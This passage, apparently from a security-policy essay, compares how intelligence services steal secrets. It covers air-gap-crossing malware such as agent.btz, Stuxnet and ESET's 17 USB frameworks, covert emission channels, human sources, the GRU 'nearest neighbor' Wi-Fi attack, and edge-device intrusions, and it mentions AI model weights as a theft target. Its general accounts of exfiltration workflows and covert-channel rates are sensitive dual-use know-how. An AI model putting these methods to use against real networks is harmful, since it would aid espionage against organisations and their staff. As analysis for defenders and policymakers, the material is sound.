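It is also unclear whether any secrets got out. Nakashima's officials said they had no evidence that agent.btz ever reached its controllers or delivered documents to them. An officer quoted by Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, said nobody could tell how much the worm had taken or who received it. According to Shachtman, the classified networks had only minimal connections to the public internet. They were not perfectly air-gapped, but the separation seems to have hindered the worm's attempts to contact its controllers. Data may also have left by USB stick, since ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, counts agent.btz among the malware that can communicate across an air gap that way.

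The Pentagon needed nearly 14 months to remove the worm and banned USB sticks from November 2008 to February 2010. The cleanup was slow partly because the Pentagon did not know its own networks well. The general in charge of defending them asked how many computers were on them and still had no answer more than a month later.

American officials suspected Russian intelligence, and Russia called the accusation groundless. Some of the officers who fought the worm doubted that any government was behind it, because it was a variant of an older worm that the security company Symantec had rated very low risk. Lynn told Shachtman that the worm was tied to a foreign intelligence service but would not give his evidence. He agreed that it was not a very capable threat, and said that this was the point. If the doubters are right, a common worm got into top-secret networks without anyone aiming it there,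 which would show how porous the networks were but not what a leading service can do.

The new defences did not stop an insider from causing a much larger loss soon afterwards. The worm may never have got any material out, but Nakashima notes that somebody transferred huge amounts from a classified network to the anti-secrecy group WikiLeaks, and that the government charged an Army intelligence analyst.

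### How Stuxnet got into Natanz

Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, was malware built to sabotage the centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The control systems there had no internet connection, and for years nobody outside the operation knew how the malware had reached them. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) gave the first detailed answer, citing intelligence sources.

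In their account, the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, for help in late 2004. The AIVD already had a source in Iran, an engineer, who set up two front companies in the hope that one would win work at Natanz. The first failed, partly because the Iranians were suspicious. The second had Israeli help, and sometime before the summer of 2007 he got into the plant by posing as a mechanic.

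He went back several times over some months to collect details of how the systems were configured, because Stuxnet was supposed to act only on one particular arrangement of equipment. Its programmers finished the first version on 24 September 2007, almost three years after the request to the Dutch. According to Zetter and Modderkolk, the source then either plugged a USB stick into the control systems himself or infected the computer of an engineer who unknowingly carried the code in.

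The operation was easier in one respect because its aim was sabotage, so nothing had to come out of Natanz once the malware was in. The source did not return, and Stuxnet kept damaging centrifuges through 2008. But preparing the attack had required information from inside Natanz, which a person collected over multiple visits.

In 2009 the attackers changed their approach and infected the computers of employees at five Iranian contractors that installed industrial control systems. The employees unknowingly carried a new version of Stuxnet into the plant. Liam O'Murchu, a Symantec researcher who analyzed Stuxnet, thinks the attackers may have become good enough to work without someone on site. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes a warning that nearly every facility with such control systems depends on contractors, many of them skilled engineers who know little about computer security.

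Using contractors kept the attackers' own people out of danger but made discovery more likely. The programmers had given the new version several ways to spread to improve the odds of reaching the right machines. It infected the contractors' other customers, then thousands of computers around the world, and researchers exposed it in June 2010.

Several parts of the story are in dispute. In January 2024 another investigation by Modderkolk, in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, named the source as Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman who worked for a transport company in Dubai and had married an Iranian. When the 2019 report came out, its reporters believed the source was Iranian, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*. The dates also conflict, because the source was supposed to have been working for the AIVD already when the request came,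 but the AIVD recruited van Sabben after it, in 2005.

The 2024 investigation also describes a different route into Natanz, a water pump that van Sabben installed there. Ralph Langner, who analysed Stuxnet in depth, objected that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet (SecurityWeek, *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*). Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, would not confirm the pump story because the matter was still classified. NL Times adds that van Sabben may not have known what he was delivering. A researcher quoted in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* says that nobody can be certain the AIVD took an active part.

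In both accounts, a recruited engineer entered the plant. This is their most reliable claim, although they share a journalist and depend on anonymous sources. The engineer's identity and what he carried remain uncertain.

Estimates of the damage from Stuxnet also differ. Erasmus School of Law mentions about 1,000 destroyed centrifuges and a delay of several years. Zetter and Modderkolk say Stuxnet did not set the programme back significantly, though it bought time for sanctions and diplomacy.

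### Seventeen sets of tools

Agent.btz and Stuxnet are the famous cases, but security companies have found other malware built to cross air gaps. In 2021 ESET compared all the publicly described examples and counted 17 "frameworks", or sets of malicious programs that work together, from about 15 years. Four of them became public in the first half of 2020.

All the frameworks were built for spying, and at least one could also carry out sabotage. They all attacked Windows computers and used USB sticks to cross the air gap. ESET found none for other operating systems. AI training clusters mostly run Linux, so these tools would not work on them, but a service could write others that would.

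Several countries appear to have built such tools. The Hacker News (2021) lists frameworks from APT28, which Western governments identify with the GRU; Equation Group, which researchers widely link to the NSA; and groups associated with China, such as Mustang Panda and Goblin Panda. Some attributions are uncertain. For example, ESET says that experts disagree about whether the Russian group Turla made agent.btz.

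Most of the frameworks let the attackers work remotely. They first broke into an internet-connected computer at the target organisation. In the cases where ESET could tell how, they usually used a malicious email or a worm. Their malware then waited for someone to plug in a USB stick and hid itself on it. When an employee used the stick on the isolated network, the malware ran and collected files. When the stick was plugged back into the connected computer, the malware sent the files out over the internet.

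In such an operation, the target's own staff carry data in and out on USB sticks, and none of them needs to be disloyal. A service can therefore sometimes reach an air-gapped network without recruiting somebody or sending an officer, but it then depends on the habits of people it cannot instruct. If the employee throws the stick away, or only ever carries files into the network, the service gets nothing back.

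A few frameworks used no computer with an outside connection. ESET thinks these relied on someone on site, either an officer or a helper, who prepared the USB stick, ran the malware and retrieved the results. This is more dangerous for that person, but it doesn't depend on an employee happening to move a stick between two networks.

### What the gap costs an intruder

About half of the 17 frameworks could send files out to the attackers but could not receive orders. The attackers therefore had to guess in advance which files to take, for example by telling the malware to copy every document of a certain type, and they could not correct the guess afterwards. Su Bin, by contrast, could go through a list of Boeing's files and mark the ones he wanted.

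The two-way frameworks could receive commands, but most supported only a few, such as stealing files that matched a pattern or running a program from the stick. Someone also had to carry a stick in to deliver each command and carry it out again to return the results. If an employee made that trip once a week, an intruder who needed ten exchanges to find the right folder would spend more than two months on a search that might take an APT1 operator an afternoon.

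How much the air gap limits the volume of stolen data is less clear. A cheap USB stick can now hold the 65 gigabytes that the FBI estimated were taken in the C-17 theft, so its capacity is not much of a constraint. But the employee might notice if the stick suddenly filled up, and the files still have to leave through the connected computer, where the company can monitor the traffic. ESET's summary of the 17 frameworks gives no totals for the data stolen with them.

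Ramsay, malware that ESET attributes to the group DarkHotel, gathered Word files, PDFs and ZIP archives in a hidden folder for later collection. Schneier reports in *Ramsay Malware* that ESET never identified the part of the malware meant to send them out, or found out how the operators retrieved anything from isolated machines. The operators may have used a tool that nobody has found, or they may never have got the files.

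### GoldenJackal and fast16

The best-documented recent campaign is by a group called GoldenJackal. According to ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024), the group used custom tools against the air-gapped systems of a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019. It then attacked a government organisation in a European Union country several times between May 2022 and March 2024, using a different, highly modular set of tools.

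Embassies are likely to have air-gapped computers, and people there have to carry files across the gap because diplomats receive correspondence online and keep their secrets offline. GoldenJackal built a second toolset, which suggests it thought the first had been worth building. This inference from effort has the same weakness as Mandiant's similar inference about APT1.

ESET discovered the embassy attack only because it recognised related tools while studying the later European attack. It published the embassy case in October 2024, five years after the first known activity there.

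In 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne published an analysis of fast16, sabotage malware used in an attack 21 years earlier. They found signs that the United States may have developed it, according to SecurityWeek. *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Symantec and Carbon Black analysed it further and concluded that it falsified simulations of the explosion that compresses uranium in a nuclear weapon. It acted only when the simulated material was denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre, a density uranium reaches only inside an imploding bomb.

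Neither analysis, as reported, shows that the computers running these simulations were air-gapped, so fast16 is not a known case of malware crossing an air gap. It is relevant because its purpose stayed hidden from the public for about 20 years. Malware of the same age on an isolated network, where fewer people look for it, could easily have stayed hidden as long.

### Iran's nuclear archive

In 2018 Israel took Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. The material was on paper and discs, with no network to hack, so Israel had to send people to carry it out.

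These people could take anything they could carry in the time they had. Unlike the users of a one-way framework, they did not have to guess at file types or wait weeks for an answer. They also came away with originals, which are harder to dismiss as forgeries than digital copies. But a burglary usually works only once, because the owner finds the documents missing, whereas someone whose files are copied may never know. A service that also wants next year's documents would normally prefer an implant or a human source.

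The archive and the WikiLeaks material are the two clear cases here in which someone took a large body of secrets that had been kept physically separate from outside networks. In both, the people who took the material had direct access to it. In the malware cases, there is good evidence that the malware got in and could move data, but no one has documented a theft of comparable size.

### Leaking signals

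A spy might also pick up the radio waves, sound, light or heat that computers give off, which avoids having to carry anything out. Governments shield sensitive rooms and machines against this under standards known by the American codename TEMPEST.

An attacker can also use malware to create such a leak deliberately. The malware encodes data as ones and zeros by, for instance, changing a fan's speed or making a status light flicker, and a microphone, camera or antenna within range records the pattern. Guri (2018), who works at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, sorts these channels into acoustic, electromagnetic, magnetic, electric, optical and thermal ones. He and his team have made many of them work in the laboratory. He assumes that the attacker already has malware on the isolated network, so his experiments address only how to get data out.

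The speed depends heavily on the channel. A computer takes minutes to warm up and cool down, so heat can carry only a few bits an hour. A light or radio signal can change thousands of times a second and still be read, if the receiver is close and has a clear view or a clean signal. At 1,000 bits a second, which would be fast for sound, a channel could send an encryption key in under a second. But it would need 20 days without a break to send 220 megabytes, the amount the hackers reportedly took on the F-22. It would need more than 16 years for 65 gigabytes, and longer for the weights of a leading AI model, which are larger.

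These channels are therefore much better suited to passwords and keys than to design files. A stolen key can be very useful if the service already has encrypted copies of the material it unlocks.

Such signals have rarely been documented in use outside the laboratory. ESET found no framework that sent data by any of them. It mentions alleged sightings but says that nobody has publicly analysed a confirmed case. Its advice to deal with USB sticks before worrying about exotic channels is sensible for most organisations.

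ESET looked at malware, but some ways of listening don't involve any. A receiver in the building next door can pick up a screen's emissions without leaving a trace on the computer. The Soviet typewriter bugs and the NSA's USB plugs carried their own transmitters, which is far more reliable than using a computer's fan to send a signal.

### How much to read into the known cases

One can read this record as a warning that air gaps fail. Malware has crossed them on American military networks and at a heavily guarded nuclear plant, and groups from several countries have built tools to cross them. The USB methods that ESET describes required patience and someone to move a USB stick between two machines, but no new scientific idea.

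Seventeen frameworks in 15 years can also look like very few. APT1 alone broke into far more organisations in half the time. The two counts are not directly comparable, because one framework can be used against many victims and most organisations have never had an isolated network to attack. *Mind The Gap* (2024), a paper on air gaps and private data, still put the number at "more than 17", which suggests that new public cases have been slow to appear.

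The count of 17 frameworks is certainly too low, though nobody can say by how much. ESET says it finds most new malware through reports that its software sends from customers' computers, and air-gapped computers send none. Three of the 17 are known only from leaked CIA documents, and ESET has never found a copy of any of them.

Failed attempts are just as hard to count. The first front company at Natanz failed, and the public knows about it only because two people talked to journalists about an operation that later succeeded. Services have presumably given up on other isolated networks without the public learning of it. Air gaps would be more effective than the list of known successes suggests if many attempts failed, and less effective if many crossings went undetected.

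The evidence most strongly supports the narrower claim that an air gap people cross every day with USB sticks protects much less than one that almost nothing crosses, since nearly every known framework depended on that traffic. How malware behaves once it is inside also affects who discovers it. The NSA discovered agent.btz because the worm kept trying to contact the internet, which a tool that only wrote to USB sticks would not have done.

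## 2010 to 2026: what a service gains and gives up when it uses hackers instead of human sources

Since about 2010, intelligence services have often been able to choose between hackers and human sources to steal the same secret. Hackers cost less for each extra target and rarely go to prison. They need nobody near the target if they stay on connected networks, but crossing an air gap usually requires somebody to carry a USB stick. Hackers can also only take what is on a machine they can reach, and they can't ask a source to explain what they find.

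### How the routes compare

The table shows the usual pattern in known operations. It includes close access because services sometimes send a team when remote hacking fails.

| | Remote intrusion | Human source | Close access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High for staff and tools, low for each extra target | Months of a case officer's time for each source | A team, a trip and equipment for each site |
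| Speed | Hours if the first email works, months against a hard target | Usually months or years | Days on site, after longer preparation |
| Number of targets | Dozens or hundreds at once | A few for each case officer | One site at a time |
| Risk of arrest | Low while the hackers stay at home | High for the source, lower for an officer with diplomatic cover | High for the team |
| Deniability | Often good | Poor once the source confesses | Poor once the police have the team and its equipment |
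| Durability | Often about a year, sometimes several | Years, if the source keeps his job and his nerve | As long as the device or the team stays in place |
| Knowledge obtained | Files and messages | Files, intentions and answers to questions | Whatever passes within range |

Most of these entries have exceptions. Fuchs supplied Soviet intelligence for at least six years, much longer than the average of 356 days that APT1 stayed in a network. But the typewriter implants in Moscow lasted about eight years without a human source. Running human sources also has high fixed costs, because the service needs secure ways to communicate with them.

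The risk of arrest depends heavily on where people are. Su Bin worked with hackers and still went to prison, because he was in Canada, where the authorities could arrest him. Xu Yanjun ran human sources and was arrested only when he travelled to Belgium. A case officer who stays in his own country and recruits people online runs little more risk than a hacker, though his source may go to prison.

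Discovery also does more lasting damage to a human operation than to a hacking operation. Maschmeyer, a political scientist who studies covert operations, points out in the American national security publication Lawfare that a victim can arrest or kill a spy. A victim who discovers hackers can cancel the passwords they stole, fix the flaw they used and remove their malware, but the hackers are free to try again.

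The difference between what hackers and human sources can learn matters most when a service wants to know someone's intentions. *Hard target espionage in the information era* (Cunliffe, 2021), a study of Western spying in Russia and China, suggests that the most important secrets, such as the aims of President Putin and President Xi, are probably in a few people's minds or in heavily guarded vaults. Hackers can sometimes learn intentions from emails, as APT1 probably did when it read the correspondence of a company negotiating with China. In 2019 somebody published over 100 gigabytes of hacked material from Russian officials, businessmen and arms dealers, some of whom had discussed sensitive matters on insecure messaging apps. But the people with the best secrets tend to be the most careful. Some members of the Russian elite reportedly use old mobile phones and take out the battery before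 they discuss Kremlin politics.

The advantage of a human source for technical secrets is that a case officer can ask why a design works, though not every source can answer. Greenglass, for example, could draw the lens moulds at Los Alamos but could not supply the formula behind them.

### Why human sources became harder to run

From about 2010, the CIA lost many of its sources in China. The public account rests on press reports, and no official count has appeared. According to reports from 2018 that Cunliffe cites, large numbers of sources in China and Iran were arrested or executed because of flaws in the internet-based system the CIA used to communicate with them. An Iranian double agent allegedly helped to expose the system, and simple Google searches then revealed the rest of it. Other press accounts suggest that a former CIA officer betrayed some of the sources in China, so the faulty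 system may not explain every loss.

The CIA had used the system partly to avoid meetings, which are the most dangerous part of running a source. But police who follow an officer to a meeting can identify one source, while a flaw in a shared system can expose everyone who uses it. After the failure, CIA officers reportedly went back to short radio bursts and personal meetings, which their colleagues had until recently considered hopelessly old-fashioned.

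Meanwhile, meeting sources in person had become harder. A case officer who travels under a false name now has to pass border checks that record fingerprints, irises or faces. Once a country has linked his fingerprints to one name, he cannot return under another. Russia began to require fingerprints from visa applicants in 2014, and China began a programme to fingerprint all foreign visitors in 2017. Both exempt diplomats when issuing visas, but border officials can still pull a diplomat aside and take his fingerprints.

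The officer also needs a plausible past. Most business travellers have left traces online for years, and a border official with a laptop can check for them. A LinkedIn account that is only six months old may be enough for the authorities to have him followed. His real past could also expose him, because facial recognition software might match him to an old graduation photograph on a classmate's blog.

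Cameras also make a case officer easier to follow. China had around 170 million surveillance cameras in 2017 and planned to have 400 million by 2020, while Moscow had about 146,000. Some of these systems can identify faces automatically. An engineer behind the Chinese system said it could trace a person's movements over the previous week and work out whom he often met. Such claims come largely from people who build or sell the technology, so they may exaggerate how well it works on a crowded street. Even so, an officer would be unwise to assume that a particular camera does not work.

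Meeting the source in a third country would avoid much of this, but Russia has restricted foreign travel for more than four million people in government, the armed forces and the security services. Serving and former members of China's Politburo also need permission to go abroad. Western officers therefore often have to meet senior sources in Moscow or Beijing.

Physical harassment has made this work even riskier. In 2016 a Russian guard tackled a CIA officer outside the American embassy in Moscow and injured him so badly that he had to be flown out for treatment. The officer had allegedly just shaken off the people following him. The same year, Chinese security officers in plain clothes seized an American consular official in Chengdu, interrogated him and forced him to confess.

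These obstacles vary by country. A leaked CIA assessment found that European border checks posed little threat to the agency's officers, because European countries used the data they collected mainly for immigration and policing. Engineers at Western companies can travel freely, accept invitations to give talks in Nanjing and answer messages from strangers. The CIA's difficulties in Beijing are therefore poor evidence that the MSS finds it as hard to recruit people from American companies.

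### The mixed results of recruiting online

If meetings are dangerous, a case officer can try to do more of the work online. Gioe, a former CIA officer, thinks social media and hacking have transformed how services find and assess potential sources. Cunliffe (2023), in *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage*, accepts this for most countries but doubts it solves the problem in Russia and China.

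His argument rests on what he calls the tradecraft paradox. Any approach to an official in Moscow or Beijing is risky, so the case officer first needs good reason to trust him. The official might be loyal to his government, or the local security service might be using him as bait. To find out, the officer has to hack the official's phone, bug his flat or talk to him, and each of these is risky enough to need some trust beforehand. In a country where approaches are less risky, the officer could get to know him over a few lunches.

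Both governments have worked to keep it that way. Russian law requires communications companies to store the content of messages for six months and records of who contacted whom for three years, so a security service that suspects someone can look back through his earlier conversations. China blocks most foreign messaging services and warns its citizens about friendly foreigners online.

According to Chinese state media, a foreign officer recruited a low-level source, known as Li, over the internet and ran him for several years through QQ, a Chinese messaging service. China's surveillance apparently missed Li during that time, even though he was using a domestic service. But once the authorities had identified the officer's account, they used its old messages to find about 40 other suspected spies. That number may not be reliable, because state media had an interest in frightening other would-be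 sources.

Some volunteers have succeeded in making contact online. Roman Ushakov, an officer in Russia's Interior Ministry, contacted the CIA through its website in 2009 and offered the names of about a dozen members of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Another Russian, the former police officer Yevgeny Chistov, reportedly got a reply within ten days. Both later met CIA officers abroad, which gave the agency a safer way to assess them. For some years, however, the agency's website carried a notice asking Russian citizens not to use it.

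Recruiting in the other direction is much easier. In 2017 Germany's domestic intelligence service accused China of targeting more than 10,000 Germans through LinkedIn and similar networks, with Chinese officers posing as academics, consultants and policy experts. Their messages looked like any others. Cunliffe does not report how many of the people targeted became sources. But a case officer who can approach thousands of people from his desk has some of the reach that only hackers used to have.

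### From a car in The Hague to a neighbour's Wi-Fi

Close access exposes a service's own officers to the greatest danger. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities expelled four GRU officers who had parked a hired car beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment in the boot for breaking into its Wi-Fi. The men had diplomatic passports, so the Dutch sent them home instead of jailing them. But the Dutch kept the equipment and later published the men's names and photographs, which made it hard for Russia to blame the operation on anyone else.

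Less than four years later, GRU hackers attacked another organisation's Wi-Fi without sending anybody to the site. *The Nearest Neighbor Attack* (Koessel, Adair and Lancaster, 2024), published by the American security company Volexity, describes the case. According to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'*, the victim was an organisation in Washington that Volexity did not name, and the hackers wanted information about Ukraine. Volexity discovered the intrusion on 4 February 2022, less than three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion.

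The hackers began by trying common passwords on many of the organisation's accounts through a public internet service, and some worked. According to the United Nations University (UNU), they still could not log in over the internet because the organisation also required a second proof of identity. The organisation's Wi-Fi evidently required only a password, but the hackers were thousands of miles out of range.

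So they looked for somebody else's computer within range. According to MITRE's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign*, they broke into one nearby organisation after another until they found a machine that was connected to its owner's network by cable and also had a Wi-Fi adapter. They reached this computer over the internet, switched on its Wi-Fi and used it to log in to the target's network with the stolen password. The neighbour's computer served the same purpose as the car in The Hague.

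Volexity called the result a close access operation without the risk that somebody would identify or detain the attackers. It was also far easier to deny than the operation in the Netherlands, where the authorities identified the four men from their passports. The hackers mostly used tools that were already on the victims' computers, which left few distinctive traces, and Volexity could not at first identify the attackers. According to SecurityWeek, it connected them to the GRU only after Microsoft published a report on the group in April 2024.

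The method works only if the target has a Wi-Fi network with weak login rules and a neighbour whose own network the hackers can enter. If the network had used only cables, no computer across the street could have joined it. The hackers avoided sending a team because they found an internet-connected device already nearby, which they could not have done at a site with no neighbours.

### Do hackers replace people or make them more useful?

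Economists call two things substitutes if people buy less of one when the other gets cheaper, as with butter and margarine, and complements if people buy more of both, as with printers and ink. Hacking each target has become much cheaper since the 1980s, so services should have recruited fewer human sources if hacking is a substitute for them and more if it is a complement.

The way services choose a route for a particular job is good evidence that they substitute hacking for human operations. Both the NSA and the Jiangsu bureau of the MSS usually tried hacking first. The Washington case fits this pattern, since the GRU found a way to do from home what it had previously sent officers to do. If services do make this substitution, they will use hackers for an even larger share of the work as cameras and border checks make human operations harder.

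The argument that hacking and human sources complement each other rests on the observation that the results of one often make the other easier. The best-known example is the theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the American government's civilian workforce. In that theft, which became public in 2015, Chinese hackers took the forms that people fill in to get a security clearance, along with the fingerprints of at least 1.1 million federal employees.

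A case officer would normally need months to learn the information in such a form. Michelle Van Cleave, a former head of American counterintelligence, said the files gave China a detailed list of most Americans with access to classified information, along with their friends and colleagues. She thought China could use the material for recruitment or blackmail. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said the United States would not have hesitated to do the same, given the chance.

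The stolen records also help China catch American case officers. The CIA kept its personnel files separately, so they were not stolen. But a Chinese analyst could compare a list of embassy staff with the OPM records and look closely at anyone missing from the records. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that China and Russia were combining clearance forms with stolen airline and medical insurance records for such purposes.

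These are mostly officials' judgements about what China could do with the data. Neither of Cunliffe's papers identifies anyone China recruited because of the OPM files. Still, a recruiter would very likely have some use for a list of candidates that includes their debts and foreign contacts.

Britain's GCHQ gave case officers more direct help. One of its programmes, Royal Concierge, intercepted booking emails from more than 350 expensive hotels. The British services could learn where a foreign official would be staying and have an officer ready to meet him, or bug his room before he arrived. GCHQ staff also sometimes befriended people online under false names and passed these contacts on to SIS, the British foreign intelligence service.

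Human sources also help hackers. An employee can give them a password, or explain which server holds the design files and when the backups run. The investigative group Bellingcat reported on a man it called Vadim, who worked for a company that ran computer systems for the British consulate in Russia. He said the FSB forced him to create a hidden way into the British visa network. Leaked files show that the CIA's hackers often needed someone to handle the device they wanted to break into, and that the agency set up a special group for this.

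A former CIA officer gave an example that complicates the substitution argument, because a technical service needed more human sources to regain access it had lost. When telephone companies replaced microwave towers with fibre-optic cables, the NSA lost millions of places where it could pick up calls from the air. The American services responded by creating departments to recruit telephone company employees abroad. The officer expected something similar to happen with immigration databases.

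The two arguments conflict less than they appear to, because one applies to a single theft and the other to a campaign that lasts years. To get one file from one connected server, a service needs either a hacker or an employee, and it will usually choose the hacker. Over a long campaign, hackers identify people to recruit, and recruits give the hackers access, as happened in the attack on the Suzhou office. The CIA and the Jiangsu bureau each kept both hackers and recruiters. That alone does not prove that cheaper hacking led to more recruitment, since they might have employed even more recruiters without it.

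### Speed, intensity and control

The table lists low cost and wide reach for hackers, but Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that operations meant to cause damage or disruption still involve a trade-off between speed, the intensity of the effects and the operator's control. He argues that undercover spies face the same trade-off because they do essentially what hackers do, which is secretly exploit weaknesses in a system that somebody else designed and controls.

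Maschmeyer concludes that an operator can maximise at most two of speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effect. Intensity is how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are. Control is the operator's power over the victim's system and over what happens when he manipulates it. An operator who hurries has less time to study the system, so he is more likely to make a mistake or get caught. Attacking more machines gives more people a chance to notice, and keeping control despite this takes more careful preparation and therefore more time.

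The first version of Stuxnet was precise and took almost three years to prepare and deliver. The later version spread more aggressively, and its creators lost control of it.

Maschmeyer thinks hackers are sometimes worse off than spies. If a spy's first plan fails, he can force a door or blackmail someone, but a hacker cannot use force or threats on a computer. Ewbank (2025), reviewing Maschmeyer's later book, reports that Maschmeyer finds cyber operations even more constrained than traditional methods.

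The 2021 article covers only operations that manipulate, disrupt or damage a system, so applying it to espionage takes some care. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) argues that the trade-off applies to almost all hacking, including spying and theft, and that secrecy should count as a fourth variable. He compares two campaigns. Russian intelligence broke into the software company SolarWinds and gained access to 18,000 of its customers, but moved slowly to stay hidden and exploited only a little over a hundred of them. The Chinese group Hafnium broke into more than 30,000 email servers quickly and made little attempt to hide.

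In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) replied that both were espionage and therefore outside his theory. He conceded that spies who hack face the same two underlying difficulties. They depend on weaknesses in the victim's system, and they must avoid discovery until they have the information they want. He also gave a different account of Hafnium, in which the group started with a small, secret operation and attacked thousands of servers only after Volexity had detected it, and Microsoft soon released a fix.

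Hackers who steal data keep whatever they have already copied when the victim discovers them, whereas saboteurs who are discovered too early achieve nothing. Hafnium's hackers could be noisy because a few days of access to an inbox may be enough to copy it. The trade-off therefore constrains a single theft less than it constrains sabotage. It is more restrictive for a service that wants to stay in a network for years, because one careless operation can deprive it of everything it would have collected later.

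American military hackers have complained about the habits that such patience encourages. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command, the armed forces' hacking organisation, inherited its methods from the NSA and needs weeks or months for operations that could help within hours in a crisis. Such delays would do little harm to a service trying to steal an engine design.

### Does AI make human sources more or less valuable?

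Mulligan, the former CIA case officer, wrote partly in answer to people who think new technology threatens human intelligence as a whole. He quotes the journalist David Ignatius, who described the problem in 2025. Even if a case officer leaves a package unnoticed and his source collects it a week later, cameras will have recorded both men's movements, and an analyst who compares the recordings months afterwards may still find the pattern.

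Mulligan agrees that this is serious and thinks AI makes it worse. Security services have long collected more recordings than their staff could watch, and software can now search them. It could recognise everyone an intelligence officer passes on the street and check whether any of them works in a ministry. But he notes that scores of people drop paper cups in any city every day, and it isn't clear how a system could tell which cup has a memory card glued inside. A security service can still investigate every piece of litter that a known CIA officer drops, so keeping officers' identities secret becomes more important.

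He argues that human sources are becoming more valuable for three reasons. First, AI will make good technical collection cheap, so many more countries will have it and none will gain much of an advantage from it. He compares this with betting on horses. Gamblers who used statistics in the 1980s made fortunes, but once everyone had the same data, the advantage went back to people who noticed something the data didn't show. Second, AI can produce large numbers of fakes to mislead the other side. If a government makes ten false telephone calls for every real one, an eavesdropper hears them all but needs somebody inside to tell him which are real. Third, AI may make electronic messages so easy to fake or intercept that case officers have to rely on personal contact.

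The example of the false calls strongly supports the view that the two kinds of collection complement each other, because neither the recordings nor the source would be much use alone. The argument from scarcity is weaker as a prediction, since a human source can become more valuable simply because services have fewer of them. Mulligan accepts this and says his argument is about the value of one additional source, which could rise even while the total falls.

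Mulligan and Ignatius therefore disagree less than they seemed to. Ignatius mainly describes how hard it is to run a source, and Mulligan describes what a service gets in return. Whether services will recruit more people depends on whether the difficulty or the benefit rises faster, and neither writer provides numbers. Mulligan's former profession may incline him to optimism, but he also describes in detail how much harder the job is becoming. As with Cunliffe's work, surveillance most affects Western officers in countries full of state cameras.

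### What each argument predicts when the network route is closed

If hackers and human sources are substitutes, a service that can no longer reach a system over the network will instead try to recruit employees, send a team to the site or alter equipment being shipped there. This costs more and takes longer, and some of its people may go to prison. A service interested in hundreds of ordinary companies would probably drop one it couldn't reach over the network and attack the rest. If it badly wants what one laboratory has, it would probably accept the added expense, delay and risk, and still have a reasonable chance of success. On this view, the service would approach the laboratory's staff more often after the laboratory disconnects its machines.

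If hacking and human sources are complements, the loss should be larger, because isolating a network also makes the human sources less productive. An operator abroad can't use an employee's password if he can't reach the network. The employee has to copy the files himself and get them past the guards, or smuggle in malware written by someone who couldn't test it on the real system. The service might decide that some sources were no longer worth the risk.

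But hackers could still help recruiters, since personnel records, hotel bookings and LinkedIn accounts are not on the isolated network. A source's description of that network would still be useful to whoever was preparing a USB stick, as one was before the attack on Natanz.

The predictions differ least for know-how, because a case officer can ask an engineer in person why a method works, whether or not the engineer's employer has disconnected its computers.

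## 2023 to 2026: Chinese intrusion through edge devices and telecom carriers

In the 2000s, hackers usually had to fool an employee to enter a company's network, as APT1 did. Since about 2023, Western governments have increasingly accused Chinese hackers of breaking in through edge devices, the routers, firewalls and VPN gateways that sit between an internal network and the internet. This method doesn't require an employee to click on anything.

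### Why hackers attack edge devices

An edge device, such as the VPN gateway that staff use to log in from home, has to respond to unknown users in order to let authorized ones through. This means hackers can also reach it from anywhere, at any time.

The owner of an edge device often has little idea what is happening inside it. The manufacturer sells it as a closed product with its own software, and the security programs that watch a company's laptops and servers often don't cover it, according to Eclypsium, an American company that sells protection for such equipment. Eclypsium quotes JPMorganChase's head of information security, who called these devices "opaque" and said that half of the critical flaws the bank had dealt with in the past year were in equipment at the edge of its network. American and allied agencies also warned in October 2026 that Chinese hackers were concentrating on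 edge devices that victims seldom monitor closely, ExecutiveGov reported.

Edge devices also handle passwords. A VPN gateway checks remote workers' logins, and a router's settings may include its administrators' passwords in a weakly protected form. An intruder who controls the device can collect these passwords and log in to other machines posing as an employee.

Finally, owners are slow to fix flaws in these devices. Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the edge-device flaws it tracked, according to SecurityWeek. One reason may be that a firewall has to restart after an update, which can cut off a whole office. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, said one hacking group attacks such devices within 48 hours of a flaw's announcement, according to a report reposted by SoylentNews.

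### How many intrusions begin there

Software flaws of all kinds have become the most common way for attackers to break into networks, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's survey. In the 2026 edition, 31 percent of breaches began with a software flaw, up from 20 percent a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) dates the incidents to between November 2024 and October 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports nearly the same share, 32 percent, among the intrusions that Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025.

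The share for edge devices alone (VPN gateways, firewalls, routers and switches) is much smaller. Eclypsium reports that they featured in 5 percent of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 survey, up from 1.5 percent. Part of that rise came from a change in how Verizon classifies attacks on remote access.

Verizon's 2025 survey found a higher share. Edge devices and VPNs made up 22 percent of the targets in attacks on software flaws, up from 3 percent the year before, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Attacks on software flaws began about a fifth of all breaches that year, so those on edge devices and VPNs began roughly 4 percent of the total.

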